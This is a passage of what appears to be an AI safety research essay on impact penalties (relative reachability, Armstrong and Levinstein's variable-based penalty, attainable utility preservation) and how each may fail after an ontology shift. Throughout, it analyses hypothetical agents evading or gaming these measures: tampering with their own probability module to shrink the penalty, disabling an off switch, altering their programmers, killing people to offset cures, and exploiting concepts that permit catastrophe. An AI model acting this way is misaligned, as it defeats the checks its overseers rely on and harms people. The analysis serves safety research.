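Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, o is the outcome, and E is the average over the agent's uncertainty. In a model made of atoms, the distance would reflect the movement of atoms. If the agent switched to quarks or quantum fields, the formula would still roughly measure the movement of matter. It would also work for something as simple as chess moves, so designers could observe the penalty working from an early stage. Self-replicating paint would receive a larger penalty than ordinary paint in all of these models.

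Nobody has such a distance. Arbital assumes one for the sake of argument, and remarks that the requirements already sound far from trivial. The distance would have to do what de Blanc's map φ does, but for every future model, and before the designers have seen any of them.

Even with such a distance, other problems would remain. Suppose the agent's task is to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It could keep the annual number of deaths constant by killing as many people as it cured. It could also alter its programmers so that they behaved as they would have if it had done nothing.

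Arbital also describes an agent that spreads across galaxies to hold everything as near as possible to its expected state. The atom penalty could cause this because it compares each atom's position with its average position under inaction. Suppose an atom will drift one unit left or one unit right with equal probability. Its average position is where it started, so leaving it alone gives a deviation of 1 and holding it in place gives 0. An agent therefore gets the lowest penalty by interfering with everything.

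In the paint example, the owner wants people to notice that their cars are pink, so the penalty shouldn't apply to that. But if the designers exempt everything that follows from a car having been painted, they also exempt whatever the self-replicating paint does next. To separate the two, they would have to specify which consequences are acceptable, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

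As a fallback, Arbital suggests using the measure to sort a plan's effects by size, so that people can check the largest. If the penalty is the same for everything, this sorting is useless too. In a discussion of the article on LessWrong, Yudkowsky imagined ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones in a day. They would miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th on their list. If 1,000 effects are tied and the checkers take them in random order, their 440 checks on the first day have only a 44 per cent chance of including the catastrophic one.

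A commenter in that discussion preferred training the agent to predict which changes people would call problematic. The agent could learn that a big change might be an important one, and would then do at least as well as an agent given a measure of size. It would also have some protection from the shift, because it might have learned other signs of importance that still worked after every change counted as big. Yudkowsky replied that such a predictor might generalise in a peculiar way that fails once the agent has new options, and that designers who didn't understand what it had learned would not foresee the failure.

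### Testing a penalty that is always 1

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of a constant penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, although nothing in their experiments changed the agent's ontology. They trained simple learning agents in gridworlds, small artificial worlds made of squares.

They first defined how reachable a state y is from a state x:

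reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state the agent is certain to reach in ten steps has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ at 1, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever reaching the state. The simplest penalty, called unreachability, is 1 − reach(current state; baseline state).

In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both routes leave the agent on the far side of the box, unable to restore the original arrangement, so unreachability is 1 for both. Krakovna and colleagues tested the unreachability penalty with three baselines, using the best of eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each. The agent still pushed the box into the corner. Once the task has forced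 one irreversible act, the agent has no reason to avoid others, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls the "what the hell effect".

A constant penalty did no harm in another gridworld, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Because the belt keeps moving, the agent can never return to the starting state, so the unreachability penalty was always 1 when that state was the baseline. The agent didn't take the diner's food, and neither did an agent with no penalty, because the objective gave them no reason to interfere. More sensitive penalties with the same baseline made the agent remove the dish, because letting someone eat it would close off future options.

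Their proposed measure, relative reachability, looks at every state in the set S of possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0 ), summed over all x in S

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. It solved the box problem because a box in a corner rules out far more arrangements than a movable box does.

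### Relative reachability in a finer model

Whether relative reachability still works after an ontology shift depends on how finely the new model divides states. Suppose γ is 1 and a robot's model records only whether a vase is intact and whether the robot is on the left or the right of the room, which gives four states. The robot can still reach all four whether it waits or crosses the room, so the penalty for crossing is 0. If it smashes the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

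The robot then adopts a model that also records the light scattered by its first action. Waiting, crossing and smashing scatter light differently, and the robot can never recover that light. Each of the four old states therefore splits into three, making twelve. If the robot crosses the room or smashes the vase, it can't reach the four states that contain the light from waiting, all of which it could have reached by waiting. The penalty for each of these actions is therefore 4/12.

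More generally, suppose that acting rules out every state that was reachable from the baseline. The second reachability in the formula is then zero wherever the first is not, which leaves

d = (1/|S|) Σ reach(s′; x)

The agent's action no longer appears in the formula, so every action except doing nothing has the same penalty, and doing nothing still has none. Like the painting agent, the agent must choose between doing nothing and taking whichever action scores highest under u. A constant penalty is a demanding condition. Simple unreachability becomes constant as soon as no action lets the agent return to the baseline state, but relative reachability can still distinguish between actions if they make different numbers of other states unreachable.

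Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that penalises gains in reachability as well as losses. In the finer model, it would penalise smashing the vase less than crossing the room. Crossing makes four states unreachable and four others reachable, for a penalty of 8/12. Smashing also makes four unreachable but only two reachable, because the vase can never be intact again, so its penalty is 6/12.

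The way their agents learned reachability could cause problems even before such limits of physics mattered. The agents first treated every state as unreachable from every other state, then recorded routes as they found them. A robot that started again with a longer list of states would have no recorded routes. Until it found some, every action that departed from the baseline would have a penalty of 1/|S|, which is almost nothing in a model with millions of states.

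On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan raised the example of an agent that has to return every air molecule to its place. Krakovna replied that the representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. It might distinguish green vases from red ones but ignore the exact positions of molecules. She also mentioned measuring the reachability of sets of states. Grouping the states into four sets, according to whether the vase is intact and whether the robot is on the left, would return the penalties to 0 and 0.5. Someone would have to sort the new states into those sets, which is easy here because the finer model still contains a vase. Where the old concept has no clear counterpart, sorting the states raises the same problem as choosing φ.

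### Which term breaks

The painting agent can lose its penalty, its objective or both. Suppose its objective either ranks the plans as before, with its mistaken preference for self-replicating paint, or gives every outcome the same score.

| | Penalty works | Same penalty for every action, none for doing nothing | Same penalty for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective ranks plans as before | Ordinary paint | Self-replicating paint or nothing, depending on μ | Self-replicating paint |
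| Objective scores everything the same | Nothing | Nothing | Undefined |

The entries for a working penalty assume that doing nothing minimises it. An agent that could lower its penalty by pinning atoms in place would act even after losing its objective.

When both terms are constant, no plan is better than any other. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* warns that this would not switch an agent off. The agent's internal systems would carry on under their own inertia, and the resulting behaviour "might well be coherent and harmful". An agent trained to acquire tools and materials might keep acquiring them.

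Still, keeping the misspecified objective while losing the penalty may be worse. The agent then searches for the plan with the highest u, which in this example is the self-replicating paint. Building such paint would take a long series of steps that an agent with no preference among outcomes is unlikely to complete by accident. This comparison rests on a guess about how agents behave when all their options are tied, which no experiment described here tests.

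This shift also seems more likely to break the penalty than the objective. The objective refers to cars and their colour, and discovering quarks gives the agent little reason to change either concept. The penalty covers every variable in the model, so it changes whenever the variables or the arrows between them change. An objective written in terms of fundamental physics, such as Arbital's goal of making diamond out of atoms, would be as vulnerable as the penalty.

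Researchers could therefore make some agents more dangerous if they found a reliable way to carry objectives across a shift but had no such method for penalties. An agent that would otherwise have lost both its objective and its penalty would keep pursuing its misspecified goal without the penalty to restrain it.

Designers could detect a flat penalty by recording R for the plans the agent rejects as well as the one it chooses. For the painting agent, the two values would change from 0.003 and 0.8 to 1 and 1. Designers would see this before the agent acted, while someone watching only its behaviour at a weight of 0.5 would learn of the problem when the paint started to spread. The check would not catch the version of relative reachability that gives a lower penalty for smashing the vase, because its penalties still differ between plans.

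## Billions of coarse variables: a penalty meant to work without exact concepts

A penalty defined in terms of atoms stops working if the agent's model of the world no longer includes atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a penalty that doesn't depend on any single concept. Designers would describe the world with millions or billions of unrelated quantities, and the penalty would apply when the agent made any combination of their values more or less likely than if it had stayed off. If this works, the penalty could survive an ontology shift that breaks the objective.

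### Comparing two sets of probabilities

Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on every variable, and differences within a cell don't count. (Designers have to divide continuous quantities into ranges.) Write V_w for the list of values in world w, X for the event that the AI's start signal gets through, and ¬X for the event that something blocks it. The penalty is

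R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates the probabilities. But designers have to leave out variables tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use. The county's total electricity use would be acceptable if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Suppose there are only two variables and the AI is choosing between three plans. (The figures here and in the later examples come from no published source, except where the text names one.)

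| Exchange, pressure | AI off | A few small trades | Exchange rigged to rise | Exchange tied to the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, high | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Up, low | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Down, high | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, low | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

The small trades get a penalty of 0.01, and the other two plans get 0.25 each. Under the last plan, the exchange is still as likely to rise as to fall, and the pressure as likely to be high as low. The plan gets a penalty only because the formula compares joint probabilities.

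Using probabilities also keeps the penalty small for effects the AI could hardly have predicted. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose ballot then decides a close election. The AI changed the result but could hardly have foreseen it, so its impact counts as low.

Adding variables should make the penalty harder to evade, since the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. But it also multiplies the number of cells, which shrinks R. Thirty independent yes-or-no variables with even odds make about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. An AI that took control of ten of those variables would have a penalty of only about one in a million. A large enough weight μ would make up for this, but with a billion variables the weight would need about 300 million digits.

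Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. One option is to add up the differences across all cells and halve the total. An AI that controls ten of the thirty variables then scores 0.999 and one that controls all thirty scores almost exactly 1, so the penalty barely rises after the first ten. Naiff and Goel suggest using the expected value of the largest gap in any single variable between the actual world and the baseline. If designers sample those two worlds independently, some variable will differ by chance, and with enough variables even an idle AI gets close to the full penalty.

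Armstrong and Levinstein's paper contains no experiments on any version of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites their paper as background but builds on attainable utility instead.

### A signal on a wire

Designers normally have to define the terms of a goal correctly, but Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the variables in their penalty don't need correct definitions. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but the variable would still sort worlds into cells. The protection comes from having so many variables that the AI can't have a large impact without disturbing some of them.

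R then depends on the world model only through the probabilities of these readings. If the AI adopts a model that makes the same predictions in different terms, R stays the same. By contrast, a penalty that counts changed variables can halve when someone rewrites the same model with different variables.

The objective has no such protection, because an order to cure cancer has to refer to cancer. John Wentworth described an extreme case in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). Some people believe in ghosts and care how happy the ghosts are, so they value a variable that corresponds to nothing real. An AI that discovered that its own objective had this flaw might score every outcome the same. If its penalty still worked, it would then do whatever changed the readings least.

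An objective can also survive in a distorted form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. People most want both trains to go straight on. If one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash. The AI's values match people's in three of the four cases, but it gives the crash the highest score. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, allowing even one wrongly scored state permits some value function that leads a strong optimiser to the worst outcome.

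Suppose a change of concepts caused the error. The objective subtracts points for delayed trains, but wreckage no longer counts as a train in the AI's new model, so a crash doesn't count as a delay. Suppose also that R covers signals on many wires, including ambulance lines and vibration sensors, and that a human signaller would have sent both trains straight on if the AI had been off. The first two columns of scores come from Cross and colleagues.

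| Outcome | Value to people | u | R | U with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Crash | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The AI sends both trains straight on at any weight above about 0.35. A penalty on changes in the number of delayed trains would have failed here at every weight, because that number is zero both after the crash and in the baseline.

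The surviving penalty catches this error because a crash disturbs many things besides the junction. If the objective had wrongly given 1.0 to turning the first train, that outcome would score 0.98, and the AI would choose it even though people value the resulting delay at 0.4. A working R limits how far the damage from a broken objective spreads, but it can't make the AI do its job well.

Armstrong and Levinstein also found a way to avoid defining the effect that people do want. Suppose they want the AI's stock tips to make them rich. They plan to announce that the advice was good if they have multiplied their fortune by ten in a year's time. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make the announcement, A:

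R = max over w of | P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A) |

Getting rich no longer counts as impact, and designers don't need to define "getting rich". Armstrong and Levinstein warn that ordering the AI to bring about the announcement would be very dangerous, because the AI could obtain it in other ways. They trust the announcement as a sign of success in worlds without the AI, and they rely on the penalty to keep the world with the AI similar to those. If the penalty failed, the announcement would no longer be a reliable sign of success either, so this arrangement brings back some of the dependence that the wires removed.

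### Harms that no variable registers

The AI still needs some concept of the wire to find it in a new model. Finding a wire is probably easier than deciding what "broken" means, but a loose definition also makes cheating easier, since forging one signal takes less effort than controlling a stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could set every variable to any value it liked. They intend the penalty to stop the AI before it makes the sweeping changes that would give it such control.

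That defence assumes that gathering power always disturbs something on the list. A list from 1850 might have included tide heights, wheat prices and telegraph traffic. Radioactive contamination would not have changed any of these until people began to fall ill. If the designers had taken their last readings before then, the penalty for causing the contamination would have been zero.

The benefit of adding variables depends on how independently they respond. Suppose a harmful plan has a 99 per cent chance of leaving any given variable undisturbed. If 1,000 variables respond independently, the plan will leave all of them undisturbed about once in 23,000 attempts. But if new physics lets the plan bypass every causal link the designers had in mind, it will leave them all undisturbed every time, and adding another billion variables chosen on the same assumptions wouldn't help.

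Naiff and Goel defend using quantities that people don't care about for their own sake. The moon's disappearance would count as a high impact even for someone indifferent to the moon, because of its knock-on effects. They propose using such a quantity when a large change in it implies a large change in something people value. This condition prevents false alarms. To catch harm, designers need the converse, that a large change in something people value implies a change in at least one listed quantity. A discovery in physics can invalidate the converse while leaving the original condition intact.

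*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model that suggests what might happen to things the list misses. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective mentions only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can always gain a little on the mentioned attributes by giving up some of another attribute. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If the robot instead has to hold all the unmentioned attributes fixed, every gain on its objective is a gain for people.

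A penalty over billions of variables would do roughly this for the attributes those variables track, but the AI could still trade away the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to protect "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Their positive result also requires the objective to score the attributes it mentions correctly, which an ontology shift may prevent.

Armstrong and Levinstein sketch another measure that needs no list. An ideal observer would randomly sample data about some future period until it could tell whether the AI had been on, meaning that one answer made the sampled data more than ten times as probable as the other did. The larger the share of all the data it had to sample, the lower the impact. The sample could include anything, so an effect of new physics should eventually show up in it. But the AI has to use its own model to estimate what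 the ideal observer would conclude, and such an observer might detect any AI, however careful.

### Changing how the AI estimates probabilities

The AI calculates R with its own probability module, which estimates how likely things are. Armstrong and Levinstein list the AI modifying this module as a known problem with their approach. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its future versions have low impact too. If designers define the module as the output of a particular box, the AI can alter the box. If R depends on how an earlier stage processes the module's inputs, changing that stage could change what R measures without changing the formula for R.

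Ordinary learning could have the same effect even if the AI isn't trying to cheat. The argument from commitment applies to changes that the AI chooses after predicting their consequences, but it is weaker for a gradual change that the AI never evaluates as a decision.

Armstrong and Levinstein note that if an AI predicts a variable badly, it will give that variable similar probabilities whether the AI is on or off. They see this as helpful because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones, but ignorance also lowers the penalty. Suppose the railway AI learns to process its inputs more efficiently and discards data about anything far from the track. It still predicts the junction accurately, but its estimate of R for the crash falls from 0.30 to 0.03. With μ at 1, the crash now scores 0.97 and sending both trains straight on scores 0.89.

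Both terms depend on the module, since the AI also needs predictions to work out u. Errors in those predictions usually lower its task score, which gives it a reason to correct them, but an error that lowers R lets it score higher. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even greater than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a false belief about impact frees the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. In this case the penalty is more fragile than the objective, unlike when the objective loses its concepts and the wires keep working.

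### Nothing happens, or nuclear war

A strict penalty also prevents large effects that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. One AI, Alice, supplies the laser's x-coordinate, and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. Each plans as if the other were off. Alice reasons that the laser will miss without Bob's coordinate, so giving the correct x-coordinate has little impact. Bob reasons the same way, and together they deflect the asteroid.

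In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy objected that even a "correct" coordinate could be dangerous if the AIs had to work out the physics themselves, because they might exploit some unintended way of influencing the world. Kosoy thought the problem could be solved safely if people supplied a formal model of the laser and the asteroid.

The scheme fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider having Alice learn general concepts of low impact for the case where Bob is off, such as "don't take over the world", and building a second agent that applies them everywhere. That agent could move around and aim the laser itself. But many concepts fit the case where Bob is off, including "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on". This concept describes low impact perfectly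 in every situation Alice considered, yet permits a catastrophe in the actual one. The second agent must also extend its objective, aiming the laser, from the same limited case, so a bad rule for extending concepts could spoil both the objective and the impact penalty.

The war concept looks artificial, but it is hard to say exactly why. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that time.

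Whether "green" or "grue" needs a time in its definition depends on the language we start with. In ordinary English, "grue" does. But suppose a language starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers things examined before the deadline that are blue and other things that are green. In that language, "green" needs the time. The two languages are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning can show which is right. Goodman's own solution was to prefer the word that people have used more often in past generalisations and predictions. This would help little just after an ontology shift, when the new concepts have no record of use. They could inherit one from the old concepts, but only if someone had already decided which new concept descends from which old one.

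Armstrong looked for a different test in *green emeralds grue diamonds*. People can see an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, but on Earth they can hardly ever learn that it is currently grue without knowing the time or the colour. This depends on the world. Armstrong imagines a planet where green suns are always visible and a large blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look green until the blue sun comes up and then look blue, so "grue" is an ordinary word for what people on Earth call white.

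In *presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to turn the idea into a rule. Concepts of low impact could use "nuclear war" but not a category that combines nuclear war with whether the other AI is on. The rule also required that switching on the other AI change the probability of any permitted combination of values by a factor of at most 100. That limit would allow the laser to cut the risk of an asteroid strike by a factor of about ten, but it would also allow the chance of nuclear war to rise from, say, one in 1,000 to one in ten. One commenter suggested reducing the factor to 2 and exempting the asteroid's deflection. Another doubted that the rule could permit "output the correct coordinate" while banning "create a program that starts a war if the other AI is on". Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the idea was sound, and he was still working on how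 to extend concepts when he appeared on AXRP in 2022.

A powerful AI could also change which concepts pass such a test. Armstrong imagines one that hides every object in a box, smashes the clocks and installs detectors for things that are currently bleen. It would then be easy to find out that something was bleen and very hard to find out that it was blue.

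## Attainable utility preservation: a penalty over goals instead of things

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner proposed in 2018, is an impact penalty that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a wide range of goals. It has no list of variables for an AI to game. Smashing a vase has an impact because it makes every goal involving the vase harder to achieve. Turning the planet into paperclips has a far larger impact because it leaves little else possible. Turner claimed that the measure needs no particular ontology. If so, the penalty could keep working even when a change in the AI's concepts breaks its objective.

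### Scoring a change in ability

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) defines goals over histories, which are sequences of an agent's actions and observations. A goal u gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and a switched-off agent scores 0 on every goal. The agent's own objective, u_A, is one of these goals.

The attainable value Q_u(a) is the average score the agent would get on u if it took action a now and then did its best for u over the next m steps. The agent can calculate this without pursuing u. It considers each observation that might follow a, finds the best next action for u in each case, and repeats this m times.

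The penalty for an action adds up the changes in attainable value over all computable goals:

R(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × | E[Q_u after doing nothing] − E[Q_u after a] |

Here ℓ(u) is the length of u's description as a program, so simpler goals count for more. The agent evaluates Q_u at the end of its plan, which helps catch slow effects. If the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the penalty for opening the door compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and then doing nothing for two. The comparison for walking starts with the door already open.

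The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off. Disabling the switch would let it achieve goals that it would otherwise score 0 on, and in Turner's example the penalty is 0.95.

To set the scale, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent works out the penalty for triggering the device, and the designers allow it a budget of N such impacts:

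U = u_A − Σ R(a) / (N × R(paperclip))

The sum covers every action in the plan, and 1/(N × R(paperclip)) serves as the weight μ. Since u_A never exceeds 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1.

In one of Turner's examples, a robot is next to a bucket of paint, and a one-way door leads into a closet. The robot gets 1 point if it spills the paint onto the next square. The penalty covers four equally weighted goals, N is 1, and the paperclip's penalty is 0.5.

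| | Do nothing | Spill the paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have the square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Could have the square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Could be in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Could be outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| U | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The robot spills the paint and then stops.

### No action affects only one goal

Turner's first theorem is that if an action changes an agent's ability to achieve its own objective u_A, compared with doing nothing, it also changes the agent's ability to achieve some other goal u. So no useful plan can leave every attainable value unchanged.

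A commenter on the post found the proof unclear and offered a simpler one. It uses a goal that scores 1 for any history beginning with action a and 0 for any history beginning with doing nothing. The goal's attainable value differs between the two choices, whatever a does to the world. This proof would hold after any ontology shift because it refers only to the agent's actions. But such a goal exists for harmless actions as well as catastrophic ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a larger penalty for a catastrophe.

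The theorem also needs the full set of computable goals, which no real agent could use. Another commenter imagined a penalty built only from goals that give different weights to intact vases and intact flowerpots. If everything in the room is broken and breakage is permanent, all these goals score 0 whatever the agent does, so the penalty is 0 for every action.

### A bonus, and a crisis of belief

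Turner asked that an impact measure be "ontology-invariant", and he judged that his own measure was. He contrasted it with relative reachability, which needs a sensible list of world states to determine which ones the agent can still reach. But invariance alone is easy to achieve. A penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action would stop an agent from ever doing anything, whatever its ontology. A reader of the 2018 post pointed out that this penalty would satisfy all of Turner's requirements except the one that the measure should capture a natural concept.

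Turner, writing as TurnTrout, gave a more intuitive argument in 2019. He asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, though still able to go about their day, and then to imagine receiving it in their usual state of mind. He predicted that the bonus would feel equally important in both cases. If impact were mainly about the state of the world, he argued, confusion about what the world contains should also confuse people's sense of impact.

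Some changes of belief do disturb people's sense of impact. A person might read a physics textbook and conclude that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner recalled having a crisis of his own two years earlier and being unsure what counted as a big deal until it passed. He thought that a new picture of the world unsettles this sense only when people can't connect the picture to anything they value, and so no longer know what they want to attain.

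This evidence comes from introspection, one part of it from a single person, and it is about people. Turner told a commenter that the theory describes why things feel impactful but doesn't yet determine what anyone should build. He added the condition that an ontology can't be ridiculous, for example by treating everything as a single state, and must let people represent what they care about. An ontology shift can violate that condition.

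Kaj Sotala, who had written about how people revise their concepts, suggested in the comments that people rebuild a broken concept by asking what they wanted it for. American law once gave landowners everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". This was harmless until there were aeroplanes, when it became unclear whether every farmer along a route could forbid the flight. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. It had never been clear from the old concept how high ownership went, and people decided by considering what they would lose if flying were banned.

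Turner liked the idea but couldn't see how the process works when the values seem undefined. Sotala replied that core values are probably feelings, such as being safe or being loved, which most changes of belief don't affect. An agent whose objective is a formula over its old concepts has no such feelings, so it would need some other statement of what the formula was for.

### The same predictions in new words

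In the bonus example, only the person's description of the world changes. Their money buys the same things whether or not they have heard of quarks. If they learned that the currency would be worthless by Friday, they would immediately feel differently about the bonus, because this new belief, unlike the one about quarks, changes what they expect to happen.

The same distinction applies to Turner's formula, where the world model affects Q_u only through the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the next action. Two models with the same probabilities give the same attainable values, penalties and choices, whatever else they contain.

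Suppose the robot with the paint judges all four goals from its camera, and the paperclip's penalty is 0.2 instead of 0.5. (The variations on this example, and the later examples about vases and trains, do not come from a published source.) Spilling the paint then scores 1 − 0.25/0.2, or −0.25, so the robot does nothing. The robot then replaces its single variable for the square's colour with 10,000 variables for flecks of pigment. It still expects to see a red square if it spills the paint and a clean one if it doesn't, so every entry in the table stays the same, spilling still scores −0.25, and the robot still does nothing. A penalty that counted changed variables would have risen from 1 to 10,000.

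The objective survives too, because u_A is also a function of histories. But the robot could cheat by fooling its own camera, as with any goal defined over perceptions. If designers define u_A over real paint instead, they need a concept of paint, and a shift in concepts can damage the objective while the penalty stays intact.

Turner's measure also handles the example of the thumb whose gravity disturbs distant atoms. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach changes an enormous number of atoms but no future observation, so it adds nothing to R.

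The formula still relies on fixed concepts of separate time steps, a list of actions, and one action that counts as doing nothing. Turner listed the possible absence of discrete time steps as an open problem. Armstrong found a case where relabelling the actions matters. He imagined a device that scrambles the agent's commands in a pattern the agent knows, so it can still do everything it could before. Once the device is on, the command for doing nothing may produce movement. The two branches of the comparison then diverge, and switching on the device gets a huge penalty. Turner thought the penalty was right, because the device interferes with the agent's ability not to act. Armstrong answered that the penalty measured something slightly different from impact, though he didn't expect this to cause bad behaviour.

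### When the agent makes a discovery

When the robot discovers something, its predictions change, and so does the penalty. Suppose the robot must still choose between spilling the paint and doing nothing, and its objective is misspecified because the owner would prefer a clean floor. The robot could learn any of three things.

| What the robot learns | R for spilling | U for spilling | What the robot does |
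|---|---|---|---|
| Dried paint jams the closet door | 0.5 | −1.5 | Nothing |
| Anyone can wipe the paint off with a damp mop | 0 | 1 | Spills the paint |
| Only the robot's own lamp can strip the paint | 0 | 1 | Spills the paint |

Raising the penalty is correct if the paint really jams the door, and lowering it is correct if a mop really removes the paint, since a mess the owner can wipe up in a minute is a small impact.

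With the lamp, by contrast, the robot has learned something true and its predictions have improved, yet the penalty has stopped protecting the floor. The owner wants the square clean but can't clean it, and the robot has no reason to restore it, though it could. The formula gives the lamp and the mop the same penalty because it measures only what the agent could achieve. Turner considered measuring people's attainable utility but found it too complicated, so he deliberately used the agent's abilities as a stand-in for ours. A discovery that makes the agent more capable than its owner weakens that stand-in, even when every belief involved is correct.

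So we can't tell from the new model's accuracy whether the penalty still works. A robot that falsely believes a mop will do the job will also spill the paint. Better data could correct that belief, but more data about the lamp would only confirm that the penalty should be 0.

The formula also doesn't penalize what the agent learns. R compares two branches inside the current model, so if the robot reads the lamp's manual on its way past, its ability to clean the square rises in both branches and the gain cancels out. Turner expected a large penalty when an agent deliberately improves itself, because that action can be compared with an alternative, but there is no such comparison for knowledge the agent gains while doing nothing.

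Discoveries also affect the penalty for making a paperclip, which sets the scale for all other penalties. Turner's agent uses the smallest nonzero value it has ever calculated for this penalty. If it learns that wire is plentiful and the value drops from 0.2 to 0.02, all its penalties become ten times as large, and they stay that way even if it later learns that the estimate was wrong. This kind of mistake tends to leave the agent idle. An agent that gained perfect control over every particle could undo anything, so its paperclip penalty would be 0. A special rule would then assign a penalty of 1.01 to every action, which would stop the agent from acting. This safeguard doesn't apply to the robot with the lamp, because the robot can undo only the paint.

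### States return in the published version

No computer can add up every computable goal, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which scores states of the world and the actions taken in them. To calculate the penalty, they take the total change in attainable value across this set, divide it by the total attainable value after doing nothing, and multiply by a weight λ. In their gridworld experiments, they drew each state's auxiliary rewards at random from between 0 and 1.

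Drawing a random number for each state requires a list of states. Suppose a household robot's model has two, vase intact and vase broken. The robot can still reach both if it waits, but only the broken state if it smashes the vase. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). With many auxiliary rewards and little discounting of the future, the robot's attainable value therefore averages 2/3 after waiting and 1/2 after smashing, a drop of one quarter. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty is about 0.17.

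The robot then switches to a finer model that distinguishes eight arrangements of the broken pieces, any of which it could make with a broom. If the designers draw new random rewards over the nine states, the averages become 9/10 and 8/9. The loss is now about 1.2 per cent and the penalty is about 0.008. This is less than the 0.03 points the robot gained by smashing the vase in the cup-fetching example, so it now smashes the vase instead of taking the detour it took under the coarse model, although neither the objective nor the vase has changed. If the finer model had instead distinguished eight ways of arranging flowers in an intact vase, the loss would have been 44 per cent.

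The designers could copy the old reward for "broken" to all eight arrangements, which would keep the loss at a quarter. They would need a translation map to do that, and they might well use the same one to translate the objective.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapted the penalty to an agent that can't see the state of the world directly and has only a belief, a probability for each hidden state S. The penalty is the average change in k auxiliary utilities between the belief b before the agent acts and the belief b′ afterwards:

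R = (1/k) Σ | E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)] |

If the agent changes its list of hidden states between b and b′, the two averages are over different lists, and their difference has no clear meaning until somebody maps one list onto the other. The later belief also reflects the human's reply, so the penalty could count new information as impact. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the off switch works, and the reply convinces it that the switch works. If the only auxiliary utility is whether the switch works, R is 0.5, even though the switch hasn't changed.

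Nayebi's agent has five separate scores instead of one. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't outweigh a breach of safety. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns these scores with small errors and plans almost perfectly, the probability of a violation stays below a constant times the combined error.

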